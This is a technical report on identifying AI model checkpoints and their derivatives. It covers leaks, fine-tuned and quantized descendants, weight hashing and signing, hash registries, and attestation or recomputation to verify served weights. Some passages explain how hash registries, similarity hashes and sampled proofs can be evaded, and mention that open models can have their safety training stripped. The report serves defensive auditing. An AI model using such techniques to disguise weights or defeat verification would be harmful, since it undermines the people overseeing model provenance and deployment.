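# Tracing AI model checkpoints with weight hashes, lineage records and watermarks

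## What it means to trace a checkpoint

An AI language model is stored as files of numbers called weights. Training sets their values, and together with the architecture (the plan for combining them) they determine what the model computes. A checkpoint is one saved state of the weights. Developers save many checkpoints during training and pick one to deploy. A model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up about 16 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. Anyone who has the files and suitable hardware can run and alter the model without asking the people who trained it.

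Tracing a checkpoint means recognising it, or models made from it, after it has left the place where it was made. Some of the tools for this are cryptographic, such as the hash, a short value computed from a file. Changing any bit of the file changes the hash completely. Other tools are written records of a model's lineage, the chain of earlier models it came from. The statistical tools are tests of whether two models resemble each other more than chance would explain, and watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's weights or in the text it generates.

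### How a checkpoint outlives its controls

A developer who keeps the weights private and serves the model through an API (an interface through which other programs send requests and receive answers) can watch for abuse, block customers and withdraw a bad version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had had the same fault, OpenAI could have stopped offering it but could not have withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded.

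Model weights most often leave their developer through open release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that a company can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse that decision. Even a cautious release ends with the weights public. Z.AI had vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model first, then widened access and offered an API, and then published the full weights. A hosting site can take a model down later, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a real barrier for casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can upload it elsewhere under a new name.

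People with permission to hold checkpoints also leak them. In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared on the forum 4chan, and users argued over whose it was. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, settled the argument by writing that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked version of an old Mistral model, VentureBeat reported. Mistral had trained that model from Meta's Llama 2, according to The Decoder, so the leaked file's lineage went back through Mistral to Meta.

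Theft is harder to document. The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. Attackers also target companies that supply AI infrastructure to others. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions at Fireworks, which has more than 10,000 customers. The attackers took datasets and "other AI-related data". Fireworks did not say that this included weights, so the article does not establish that any were stolen.

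The most mundane route, in which the owner copies the checkpoint to another data centre, may matter a good deal to an inspector. Although nothing has leaked, the access logs, locked rooms and hardware checks at the original site do not cover the second copy. An inspector who examined the files at the first site has to establish again that the second site is running the same ones.

### What people do to a checkpoint

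Few models stay as their developers released them. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), a study of how to recognise altered models, tests four common changes: fine-tuning, quantization, pruning and merging. Distillation should be grouped with these changes, though it works differently.

Fine-tuning trains an existing checkpoint further, usually on narrower data, and how much the weights change depends on how long the training lasts. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. This changes every file, but the rounded numbers stay close to the originals and the model behaves almost as before. Pruning removes weights that contribute little, either by setting them to zero or by cutting out whole parts of the network.

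Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. In the simplest version, each weight of the new model is a weighted average of the matching weights a and b from two parents, α·a + (1 − α)·b, where α is the first parent's share. This requires the parents to have matching shapes. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, a tool for checking lineage, note that in practice the parents are mostly fine-tuned versions of one common ancestor.

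Distillation trains a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. The student's developer needs only those outputs, so the process transfers no weights.

A small family of models makes the differences concrete. Take model A, with 8 billion parameters and files of about 16 GB. Five later models come from it:

- an exact copy, on someone else's server;
- a quantized version at roughly 4 bits per weight. Bin Adil and Aamir give 4.4 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model that would take roughly 15 GB in full, so A would shrink to a little under 5 GB;
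- a fine-tuned version, which a law firm has trained further on contracts;
- a merge, half A and half another model of the same shape, B;
- a student, which started from unrelated weights and learned from a large collection of A's answers.

Some models are both a descendant of one model and a student of another. The fingerprinting study *AttnDiff* (2026) includes one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, among its test cases. Its weights started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and its training data came from DeepSeek's R1, so it would be correct to trace it to either one.

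Nobody knows exactly how many such models exist. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its open Qwen models had produced more than 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, counted 151,448 on its own platform in an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, with 180 to 210 new ones arriving each day. An itemised table from Hugging Face gives a lower total for Qwen of 134,553, which includes 94,320 adapters (small sets of extra weights that a user loads on top of the original model), 28,908 fine-tuned versions and 9,564 quantized versions. The table lists no merges for Qwen or any other developer in the top twenty. That can't be right, since merging is popular enough to have its own software. The counting method probably can't detect merges. Tallies that rely on what uploaders declare can therefore be misleading, and more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face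 declare no parent, according to a measurement that Bin Adil and Aamir cite.

### Five questions for an auditor

In this report, an auditor is anyone with a reason to identify a model, such as a regulator, a developer enforcing a licence, a hosting site or an outside researcher. Casper and colleagues divide the task into asking "What model is this?" and asking how it has been modified since release. Finer distinctions help because the evidence differs from case to case.

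1. Is this the same file? The auditor has two sets of files, or one set and a trustworthy hash of the other, and wants a yes or no about the bytes.
2. Does this model derive from that one? Here the bytes may all differ. What matters is whether the suspect's weights started from the other model's weights.
3. Which model is this server running? An operator who advertises A might be serving the quantized version because it is cheaper, or something else entirely, and the auditor usually sees only the answers that come back.
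4. Which model wrote this text? There may be no server to query and no suspect files, just a document.
5. Did someone train this model on another model's outputs? This is the question behind the disputes over large-scale distillation in 2026.

Here is how the five later models come out on the questions that concern a model's origin:

| Later model | Same files as A? | Weights started from A's? | Trained on A's outputs? |
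|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quantized version | No | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuned version | No | Yes | No |
| Merge with B | No | In part | No |
| Student | No | No | Yes |

Of the models in the table, only the exact copy passes a test of identity, and changing a single byte would make it fail. A test of descent should detect the quantized, fine-tuned and merged versions, but not the distilled student. Bin Adil and Aamir state that no method based on examining weights can detect distillation.

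Whether an auditor should focus on identity or descent depends on what they are worried about. A hosting site that has banned one particular file can make some progress with identity tests. Someone worried about missing safeguards also needs to test for descent. Tse and colleagues describe how a skilled team can strip the safety training out of an open model and publish the result, which people with no technical skill can then download and run. The dangerous model is then a descendant whose files match nothing the original developer released. Descent may also matter for legal duties, if a rule still applies to a model after it has been modified.

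### White-box and black-box access

An auditor's access to the model limits which questions they can answer. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes the two usual levels of access. With white-box access, the auditor has the weights and architecture and can observe intermediate values as the model runs. With black-box access, the auditor can only send queries and read the text the model returns, sometimes along with the probabilities it assigned to different words.

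White-box tests, which examine a model's weights, are considerably more reliable than tests of its answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) attributes this to the weights being the same each time an auditor checks them, whereas answers vary because most systems choose each word partly at random. An operator can also change the answers without changing the weights, for instance by adding hidden instructions to every query or filtering the replies.

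White-box and black-box access do not correspond closely to open and closed models. Suppose the law firm in the example sells its fine-tuned version of A as an online service. The auditor can study A's public weights, but the firm's model is still a black box. To compare the two models' weights, the auditor would need the firm's cooperation or a legal power to demand the files.

### How often a test is wrong

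A matching hash is almost never a coincidence. But models with no common ancestor can resemble each other on statistical tests, either by chance or because they share an architecture and much of their training data. So a raw resemblance score means little until the auditor knows how unrelated models score.

The p-value is the probability that an unrelated model would score at least as high as the suspect did. If 3 unrelated models in every 1,000 score that high, the p-value is 0.003. People often misread it as the probability that the suspect is unrelated. The p-value also depends on which unrelated models are in the comparison. Bin Adil and Aamir's reference collection includes OpenLLaMA, whose weights have the same shapes as those of Meta's Llama but were trained independently. They include it because a test tried only on easy cases will look better than it is.

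An auditor picks a cut-off and flags every model with a p-value at or below it. The false-positive rate is the share of unrelated models that the test flags. If the p-values are accurate, a cut-off of 0.001 gives a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

That sounds very safe. Now let the auditor screen 100,000 models for descendants of A, when 10 real ones exist and the test finds 80% of them:

- true hits: 10 × 0.8 = 8
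- false alarms: 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100

The auditor ends up with 108 flagged models, of which 8 descend from A. A flagged model has only about a 7% chance of being a real descendant, even though the test clears 99.9% of models that don't descend from A, because the base rate is low. Only one in 10,000 of the models screened is a real descendant. The auditor screened 100,000 models, but Hugging Face had 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, and the same test would wrongly flag about 2,900 of them.

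The same test gives a much more reliable result for a single suspect model when there is already some evidence of descent. A flag is 800 times as likely for a descendant as for an unrelated model (0.8 divided by 0.001), so it multiplies the odds of descent by 800. In the mass screen, the odds rise from about 1 to 10,000 to about 8 to 100. If a former employee's testimony had already put the odds at 1 to 1, a flag would raise them to 800 to 1. A second test on the 108 flagged models would help in the same way, provided its mistakes are independent of the first test's. This is difficult to guarantee, because shared architecture or training data could cause false flags in both tests.

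Screening tools often compare each suspect model with many possible ancestors, and every comparison could produce a false match. With 37 candidates, the number in Bin Adil and Aamir's reference collection, a false-match rate of 0.1% per comparison becomes about 3.6% per model if the errors are independent. Very low error rates also take a lot of data to demonstrate. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool produced no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models, which is a good result, but a test with a true error rate of 2.8% would have a 5% chance of doing equally well. Supporting a claim of 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 comparisons without a false match. The 107 comparisons also involved only 15 suspect models, each compared with 8 candidates, so they provide less evidence than 107 independent trials would.

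Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst mistake a tracing tool can make, and they accept more missed descendants to avoid it. *AttnDiff* notes that a wrong attribution can draw a legitimate open-source developer into a copyright dispute. That trade-off seems right when the tool is used to publicly name a culprit. An agency looking for a stolen and dangerous model might reasonably make the opposite choice and accept a hundred false leads to avoid missing it, as long as a flag leads to a closer look and not to a penalty.

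The 80% detection rate in the example may also be too high when someone is trying to hide a stolen checkpoint. Researchers mostly measure detection rates on models that people altered for ordinary reasons, such as making them smaller or better at law, whereas a thief can choose alterations that defeat the test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people can circumvent such methods but still judges them informative in many cases. Even with a careful adversary, a match is good evidence of copying if the test is sound and the base rate is sensible, but the absence of a match is much weaker evidence that the model wasn't copied.

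## Hashing and signing the weight files

An auditor can use cryptographic hashes to check whether two checkpoints are the same without having both sets of files, which a byte-by-byte comparison would require. Identical files always give the same hash, so if a developer publishes the hashes of a model's weight files, an inspector elsewhere can check a 16 GB copy against a few lines of text.

### What a hash guarantees

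SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits for an input of any size, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. In ASCII, "h" and "H" differ by a single bit, yet the two hashes have no visible relation. Changing any one bit of the input flips about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows how to predict which ones without computing the new hash.

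*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a paper on a system for checking models on graphics processors (GPUs), describes two security properties of hashes. Collision resistance makes it impractical to find two inputs with the same hash, so nobody can prepare a harmless model and a dangerous one that share a hash and later swap them. Preimage resistance makes it impractical to work back from a hash to an input that produces it, so a developer can publish the hash of secret weights without revealing them.

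Accidental matches are not a practical concern. SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible values, so the chance that any two of a billion different files share a hash is less than 1 in 10^59. An auditor could screen every weight file on Hugging Face without expecting a single false match, which avoids the base-rate problem of statistical tests.

Plain SHA-256 works through a file in sequence, and each step needs the result of the one before. A Merkle tree removes that dependence. The program cuts the file into blocks, hashes each block separately, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one value remains, the root. For four blocks with hashes h1 to h4, writing H for the hash function and ‖ for joining end to end:

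root = H( H(h1 ‖ h2) ‖ H(h3 ‖ h4) )

A change in any block changes the root. With the 8,192-byte blocks that Gan and Ghodsi use, model A has 1,953,125 blocks and needs 21 rounds of pairing. Many processors can hash blocks at once, and if one block changes, the program redoes only that block's hash and the 21 pairings above it. But the root differs from the plain SHA-256 hash of the same file, so two parties comparing results must agree on the method and the block size.

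### Signing a list of hashes

A hash alone does not identify its source. Someone who replaces a model on a download page can also replace the hash printed beside it. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that attackers have already exploited weaknesses in how people share open models, and they list replacing a model with malware among the risks. A digital signature ties the hash to a signer.

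The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard format for doing this called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, set out what the signature file contains. The whole procedure goes like this:

1. The signer's software hashes every file of the model: weights, configuration, and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces that the model reads. It can hash very large files in parts.
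2. It writes a manifest, which is a list of file paths with the hash of each.
3. It signs the manifest once and stores the result in a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
4. If the signer uses the Sigstore service, the software also enters the signature in a public log.
5. Later, a user's software checks the signature, hashes the files on disk again and compares each result with the manifest.

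The signature covers the list because separate signatures on each file would let someone combine genuine files from different versions. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this as a drawback of the older approach and demonstrates the new one on a small IBM model called Granite. The signed model passes verification at first, but fails after one configuration file is deleted.

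That failure is the right result for a user who wants the complete package, but it could mislead an auditor, since the weights in the demonstration had not changed. An auditor interested in the weights should look at which entries failed, which the format allows. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains that separate hashes let users check only the files they need.

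### What a signature proves about the signer

In traditional signing, the signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the manifest. The user has to learn from another source who owns the key, and anyone who steals the private key can sign as its owner until people stop trusting it.

Sigstore replaces the long-lived key with a login. The signer logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, or an automated training system presents its own identity. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that ties a signing key to that identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the certificate as lasting just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into an append-only log, and the user receives a proof of the entry that still works after the certificate expires.

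A valid Sigstore signature therefore proves that whoever controlled a named account signed the manifest at about a given time. Someone who takes over the account can still produce a valid signature, but a developer who watches the log for its own name will find any signature it did not make, including one by a rogue employee. This only works if developers watch the log, which Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the software package that implements OMS, tells them to do.

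With either method, someone can sign a model they didn't make. NVIDIA's catalogue displays a "signed" badge on Llama 3.1, which Meta trained, and the signature shows that NVIDIA published those files. CoSAI lists intellectual property protection as a benefit of signing, because an outsider cannot pass off a model as the work of a developer who signs everything. But a thief can sign a stolen copy of A under their own name, and the signature will be valid. If A's developer had signed the same files earlier, the dated log entry would be good evidence of who had them first.

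Signatures also can't reveal tampering that happened before signing or identify who leaked a copy afterward. Google, which helped build the software, states that its guarantee assumes an uncompromised training system. If an insider alters the weights before anyone signs them, the altered version will still pass verification. To address this, CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. After signing, every copy carries the same signature, and *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that the Sigstore log records who signed a file but not which site distributed it. So neither the hash nor the signature can show which of ten customers leaked A. To trace the leak, the developer would need to have given each customer a slightly different copy.

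### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA is the clearest case of adoption. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. It describes NGC as the first major model hub to do so. Users check the signatures with a certificate they download from NGC's own server. An attacker who controlled NGC could in principle replace the model, signature and certificate together, so an auditor would be safer getting the certificate from another source or keeping an old copy.

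OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Google's Kaggle, another site for sharing models, automatically signs each model during upload, using the identity of the uploader's account. This would stop a stranger from posting a model as Meta, but it would not prove that the uploaded files are the ones that came out of training. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) identifies the lack of such proof as a basic gap on model hubs.

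Signature verification has lagged behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, a July 2026 study of how servers load models, found that operators still had to arrange verification by hand when they downloaded a model. Red Hat distributes a tool that verifies models automatically, but operators have to install it and mark the workloads it should cover. An auditor therefore should not assume that a company running a signed model has ever verified the signature.

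### Whole files or tensors

OMS hashes files, but the same weights can be stored in different files. Hubs often offer a model in more than one format, and developers can split the weights into different numbers of files. Converting the format or splitting the weights differently changes the bytes on disk but not the weights, so the file hashes no longer match.

Hashing a model's tensors instead of its files gives a result that doesn't depend on how the files store the weights. A tensor is an array of numbers, such as the weights of one layer. Sentry loads the model into a GPU's memory, goes through the framework's table of layers in order, and hashes the tensors there.

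This requires a canonical (fixed) order for the tensors, and fixed rules for how to represent the numbers and where to cut the blocks. Sentry offers three methods. One joins all the tensors before cutting them into blocks, another cuts up each tensor in place, and the third computes a root for each layer and then combines the roots. These methods generally produce different final hashes for the same model. OMS avoids most of these choices by hashing files. Sigstore's package mentions tensors as a possible unit, but version 1.1.1 supports only files and parts of files.

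Hashing each layer separately also helps with tracing, because people who fine-tune a model often freeze some of its layers, leaving them unchanged by training. Gan and Ghodsi suggest using layer hashes as an audit trail in such cases. If the law firm froze half of A's layers, the hashes of those layers would still match A's, and a match on millions of trained weights cannot be a coincidence. This is the only case in which an exact hash can establish descent. The auditor would need to ignore tensors that still hold standard starting values, such as all zeros, because unrelated models could share them. If the firm trained every layer, even slightly, none of the layer hashes would match.

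### How fast hashing can go

Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. The model was 8.6 GB in their tests, so model A would need about 48 seconds at the same rate. That is fast enough for an inspection, but a nuisance for a company that wants to check a model every time a server loads it.

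On an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU, Sentry's fastest method was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the CPU, reaching the highest figure when hashing GPT2-XL with SHA-3. The speedup for SHA-256 was smaller, up to 30 times on the same GPU, because modern CPUs have built-in instructions for SHA-256, which made the baseline much faster. The fastest method needed 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL, while joining the tensors together first took an extra 8.6 GB. Four types of GPU produced identical hashes, which matters if the developer and the auditor own different hardware. GPT2-XL was the largest model tested, but many current models are far larger.

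In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) present an Intel Labs design for checking models larger than 100 GB. They expect GPUs to cut a 100 GB check from minutes to seconds, but they report no timings, and the paper's "Performance Results" section is empty. Seconds seems plausible, because the weights would take about 3 seconds to reach the GPU over the 32 GB per second connection they assume. They also give a figure of under a millisecond per gigabyte, which could only hold for weights already in GPU memory. The design would also have the hardware attest to the result, but they list this capability as still to come.

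### Model A and its five relatives

Suppose that A's developer has published a signed manifest, and an auditor hashes the five later models from the earlier example.

An exact copy of a model has the same hash as the original for every weight file, no matter who runs it or what they call it. If the operator has renamed the files, the paths in the manifest will be wrong, but the hashes will still match. *Lagged Coupling*, a 2026 study of how models develop during training, hashed each public Pythia checkpoint it used and found that a widely copied release of one 2.8-billion-parameter model contained the weights of a sister model. The files had normal sizes and loaded without error, so only comparing their contents could have exposed the mistake.

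The other four models do not match, assuming that the law firm's fine-tuning changed every layer. The auditor would get the same result for a model unrelated to A.

Much smaller changes have the same effect. In the 16-bit format that developers commonly use, flipping the last bit of one of A's 8 billion weights changes that weight by less than 1%. Users would be unlikely to notice a difference in the model's answers, but the hash of the file containing that weight would be completely different and would not show that the change was small.

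If the weight hashes match, the auditor knows that the two files are the same, but not who copied from whom. A mismatch shows only that the files differ somewhere. The auditor learns almost nothing about descent from it, because a modified descendant of model A is just as certain to fail the test as an unrelated model.

Developers can close part of the gap by signing more versions. CoSAI recommends a new signature for every model produced by fine-tuning, quantization or distillation, and a developer that publishes its own 4-bit version of A can sign that too. But many people download quantized versions made by someone else, and the signature on A's original weights doesn't let them tell a faithful 4-bit version from one that somebody has tampered with. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this problem the verifiability gap. An auditor could try to repeat the quantization and compare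 hashes, but different software or hardware may round some weights differently, in which case even an honest version's hash won't match.

### A registry of known hashes

Hashes become more useful when somebody collects them in a registry. Each entry would hold the hash of a weight file, the name of the model, the submitter and a status such as "stolen" or "withdrawn". Developers could submit hashes without handing over the weights. The registry would have to require signed submissions and check the claims behind them, or a company could list a competitor's model as stolen.

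A hosting site would hash each new upload and look up the hash in the registry, which takes a fraction of a second even with millions of rows. A cloud provider could do the same when a customer loads a model, if it had access to the files. The registry should list each weight file separately, so that a single match is enough to identify the model. It should leave out tokenizers and licences, which unrelated models often share.

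A registry of banned hashes is easy to evade. Anyone who can write a few lines of code can flip one bit in the file, which changes the hash. If the registry is public, they can check that the new hash isn't listed before uploading. Many people would evade it unintentionally by quantizing the model or converting it to another format. The registry would catch careless people who re-upload an unchanged file. I expect that would make it worth having, since it costs so little, but it would do very little to stop a thief.

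The same sensitivity is useful when the list contains permitted models. If a data centre may run only those models and an inspector hashes the model files there, an operator who has changed even one bit will fail the inspection. The inspector still needs to know that the processors are running the files on disk, which takes hardware proof or something like it.

### Hashes that tolerate small changes

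Storing the hash of every block in A's Merkle tree, not only the root, would be an obvious improvement and would take up 62.5 MB. Flipping one bit would then change one block, and the other 1,953,124 would still match. Each of those matches would be as trustworthy as an ordinary hash match. To avoid every match, someone would have to change at least one weight in every block, or about 0.02% of A's weights. A short program could do that in seconds too, and quantization does it automatically.

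Similarity-preserving hashes can show how close two models are, because similar inputs give similar results. One well-known kind treats all of a model's weights as one vector, an arrow in a space with 8 billion dimensions. The registry picks 256 random directions and, for each, records a 1 if the arrow points more towards that direction than away from it, and a 0 otherwise. If the angle between two models' arrows is θ radians, the expected share of differing bits is θ/π.

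Two unrelated arrows in so many dimensions are almost at right angles, so they differ on about 128 of the 256 bits. If quantization moved A's arrow by 10% of its length, the angle would be about 0.1 radians and the quantized version would differ from A on about 8 bits. A half-and-half merge of A with an unrelated model of similar size would differ from A on about 64 bits. The student would differ from A on about 128 bits, as an unrelated model would.

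This tolerance weakens collision resistance. Someone who knows the 256 directions can calculate a small adjustment to the weights that flips any bits they choose. With 8 billion weights, flipping all 256 bits takes a change of roughly √(256 / 8,000,000,000) of the arrow's length, or 0.02%, which is far less than the change from quantization. A thief could use this to disguise A, and a malicious competitor could make an innocent model look like a copy. Keeping the directions secret would prevent the calculation, but then only the registry could compute the hashes, and outsiders would have to trust the matches it reported.

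A similarity-preserving hash also gives a score instead of a yes or no, which brings back false positives and the base-rate problem. Someone can also defeat it without knowing the directions it uses, by reordering a network's internal units along with their connections. This can leave every output unchanged while moving the weight vector a long way. An auditor who has both sets of weights can look for such reorderings and undo them, but a 256-bit hash contains far too little information to do this.

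## Proving which weights a server is running

Even if every file in a data centre matches model A's signed manifest, the operator might be using different weights to answer customers. The inspector needs evidence connecting the files on disk to the text customers receive.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without the developers' regional restrictions, often at a lower price. They found 17 of these services used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints, each a single model at one address, from three of the services, and 11 gave answers that did not fit the advertised model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on a set of medical exam questions through the official API and about 37% through the resellers.

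An auditor has five ways to check a live service, and they ask very different things of the operator:

| Method | What the operator must do | What the auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Run the model inside protected hardware | The chip maker, the software inside, and the physical security of the machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Commit to the weights in advance and compute a proof for each answer | The cryptography |
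| Recomputing a sample | Keep logs, and share the weights with the auditor or a neutral facility | That the logs match what customers received |
| Hashing all traffic | Send every connection through a monitored gateway and store what passes | That no hidden connection exists |
| Testing the API | Nothing | A reference copy of the model, and that the operator treats test questions like any others |

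### Remote attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor. It keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change what is inside. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of what it has loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one to tie safety test results to a particular set of weights:

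1. The operator starts the TEE from a published software image. The hardware hashes the firmware and the image as they load, and the software inside creates a fresh pair of encryption keys.
2. The hardware signs those hashes together with the new public key. Its own signing key never leaves the chip.
3. A remote party checks the signature against the chip maker's public key, and compares the hashes with those of the image they expected.
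4. The model's owner encrypts the weights so that only this TEE can decrypt them, and sends them in. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
5. The software decrypts everything, hashes it and runs the test. The hardware then signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the weights, code and questions.

The hardware attests to the software image, and that software computes the hash of the weights. A faulty or malicious image could report A's hash while running different weights, so Schnabl and colleagues want the image and the scripts that build it to be public.

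The signed result goes into a public log. When a customer later sends a prompt to a TEE running the model, the TEE returns the answer with a statement linking it to the prompt, the weight hash and the test score. A developer who passed the test with one model could not serve a different one under the same result.

The TEE can also attest to a conversion by quantizing the full model itself and signing a statement containing the hashes of both versions. Users could then check a 4-bit version of A, which they can't do with the signature on the original weights alone.

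Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was slow. It ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which use ordinary processors instead of GPUs, and produced 1.84 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, so a 500-token answer would take four and a half minutes. The 16-bit model on a GPU produced 202 tokens per second. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the TEE, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without one, and $0.12 on the GPU. At these prices, the TEE costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary lists it as 21.7 times, which is the ratio for the ordinary processor without a TEE.

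Newer hardware has removed most of this penalty. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) built KNOX, a system for regulators to test AI agents. It runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which both support TEEs. KNOX hashes the weights once per run. For every call to a model, it then signs a record containing the weight hash, the input and the output, so an auditor who expected A would see a different hash if the operator had loaded the quantized version. The hardware attestation takes about 4 milliseconds, and each further signature takes about 0.1 milliseconds. In tests with models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, KNOX added less than 1% to the running time. This figure excludes the initial hashing and the slowdown from using a TEE, which was below 7% in earlier benchmarks cited by Duddu and colleagues.

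The auditor still has to trust the chip maker, because every signature depends on the maker's keys. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose the attestation it trusts. But this would put the weights in several TEEs, and a flaw in any one TEE could expose the weights.

Physical security is the more pressing worry, because the suspect usually owns the machine. KNOX's guarantees don't cover attackers with physical access, and Duddu and colleagues acknowledge recent attacks that extracted secrets from TEEs through the connection between processor and memory. They expect the guarantees to hold once manufacturers build defences. Until then, an attestation from a rack that only the operator can reach deserves much less confidence than one from a guarded rack.

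### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that works much like a hash. The operator then computes a proof that the committed weights produce a given answer to a given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Long proving times have kept this method out of ordinary use. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for two earlier systems. zkLLM, from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove a single step of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. A model takes one step per token, so a 2,000-token answer would need more than 18 days. A 2025 system by Chen and colleagues took 2,646 seconds per token on the 7-billion-parameter version.

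*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) handles a much larger model by proving only part of the computation. In its one recorded run on Llama 2 70B, committing to the weights, which the operator has to do only once, took 5.4 hours. A single inference then took 13.9 hours, nearly all of it spent running the model in whole-number arithmetic. Committing to the 163 chunks of the computation and proving five of them took 21 minutes. The proof was 4.34 MiB, and an ordinary processor checked it in 46 seconds without the weights.

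The verifier checks five of the 163 chunks, or 3%. If it picks them at random after the operator has committed to all of them, an operator who altered one chunk would have a 97% chance of escaping detection, and one who altered half would have about a 3% chance. Replacing A with another model changes every chunk, so sampling is enough to detect that, but it is likely to miss a small, targeted edit. The proof covers a quantized version of the model, so the auditor needs separate evidence that this version came from A.

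### Recomputing a sample of answers

Running the model again takes far less compute than proving that it ran correctly. The operator logs prompts and answers, and the auditor runs a few of them through the declared weights. The auditor can process a prompt and its finished answer in one pass, which is often three to five times as fast as generating the answer token by token, according to Karvonen and colleagues.

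Proving which weights a server is running is difficult because the same weights can give different answers to the same prompt, even when the operator has turned off random word choice. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost to rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A GPU splits its sums among many small units, and the order depends on the type of GPU, the software, and the number of requests the server is handling together (the batch size). Occasionally the difference changes a token, which may change everything after it.

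Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts. Differences between machines can be larger. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), Yuan and colleagues compared 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and the outputs of reasoning models diverged within about 100 tokens on nearly every maths problem. An auditor who required identical text would therefore frequently accuse honest operators.

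One solution is to compare the model's internal values, which rounding changes only slightly. *TOPLOC* (2025) has the operator save a compressed record of them, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. It reports catching every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues dispute the result for precision, saying that TOPLOC's single cut-off for all models misses changes as small as quantization. The cut-off seems to be at fault, because TOPLOC's records revealed 4-bit quantization when Karvonen and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model.

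Internal values show that the declared weights processed a text, but not that those weights generated it. An operator could run the declared model on text from another source and report the genuine values. This would save no money, since the declared model still has to run, but an operator might have some other motive.

Karvonen and colleagues' own main method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of tokens. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the server adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest. If the operator and the auditor start from the same random seed, they add identical noise and should nearly always pick the same token. Where they differ, the auditor measures by how much the operator's token lost:

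gap = (highest noisy score) − (noisy score of the operator's token)

More than 98% of tokens matched between honest machines, and the mismatches usually had small gaps. Within 300 tokens, the average gap separated 4-bit quantization from honest service almost perfectly. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With mixed GPU types, the method still caught 4-bit quantization, but on one of the three models it could not reliably tell a slightly raised randomness setting from honest variation. The operator only has to record the seed. For open models, an auditor doesn't need the seed if it asks the service to pick the highest-scoring token every time.

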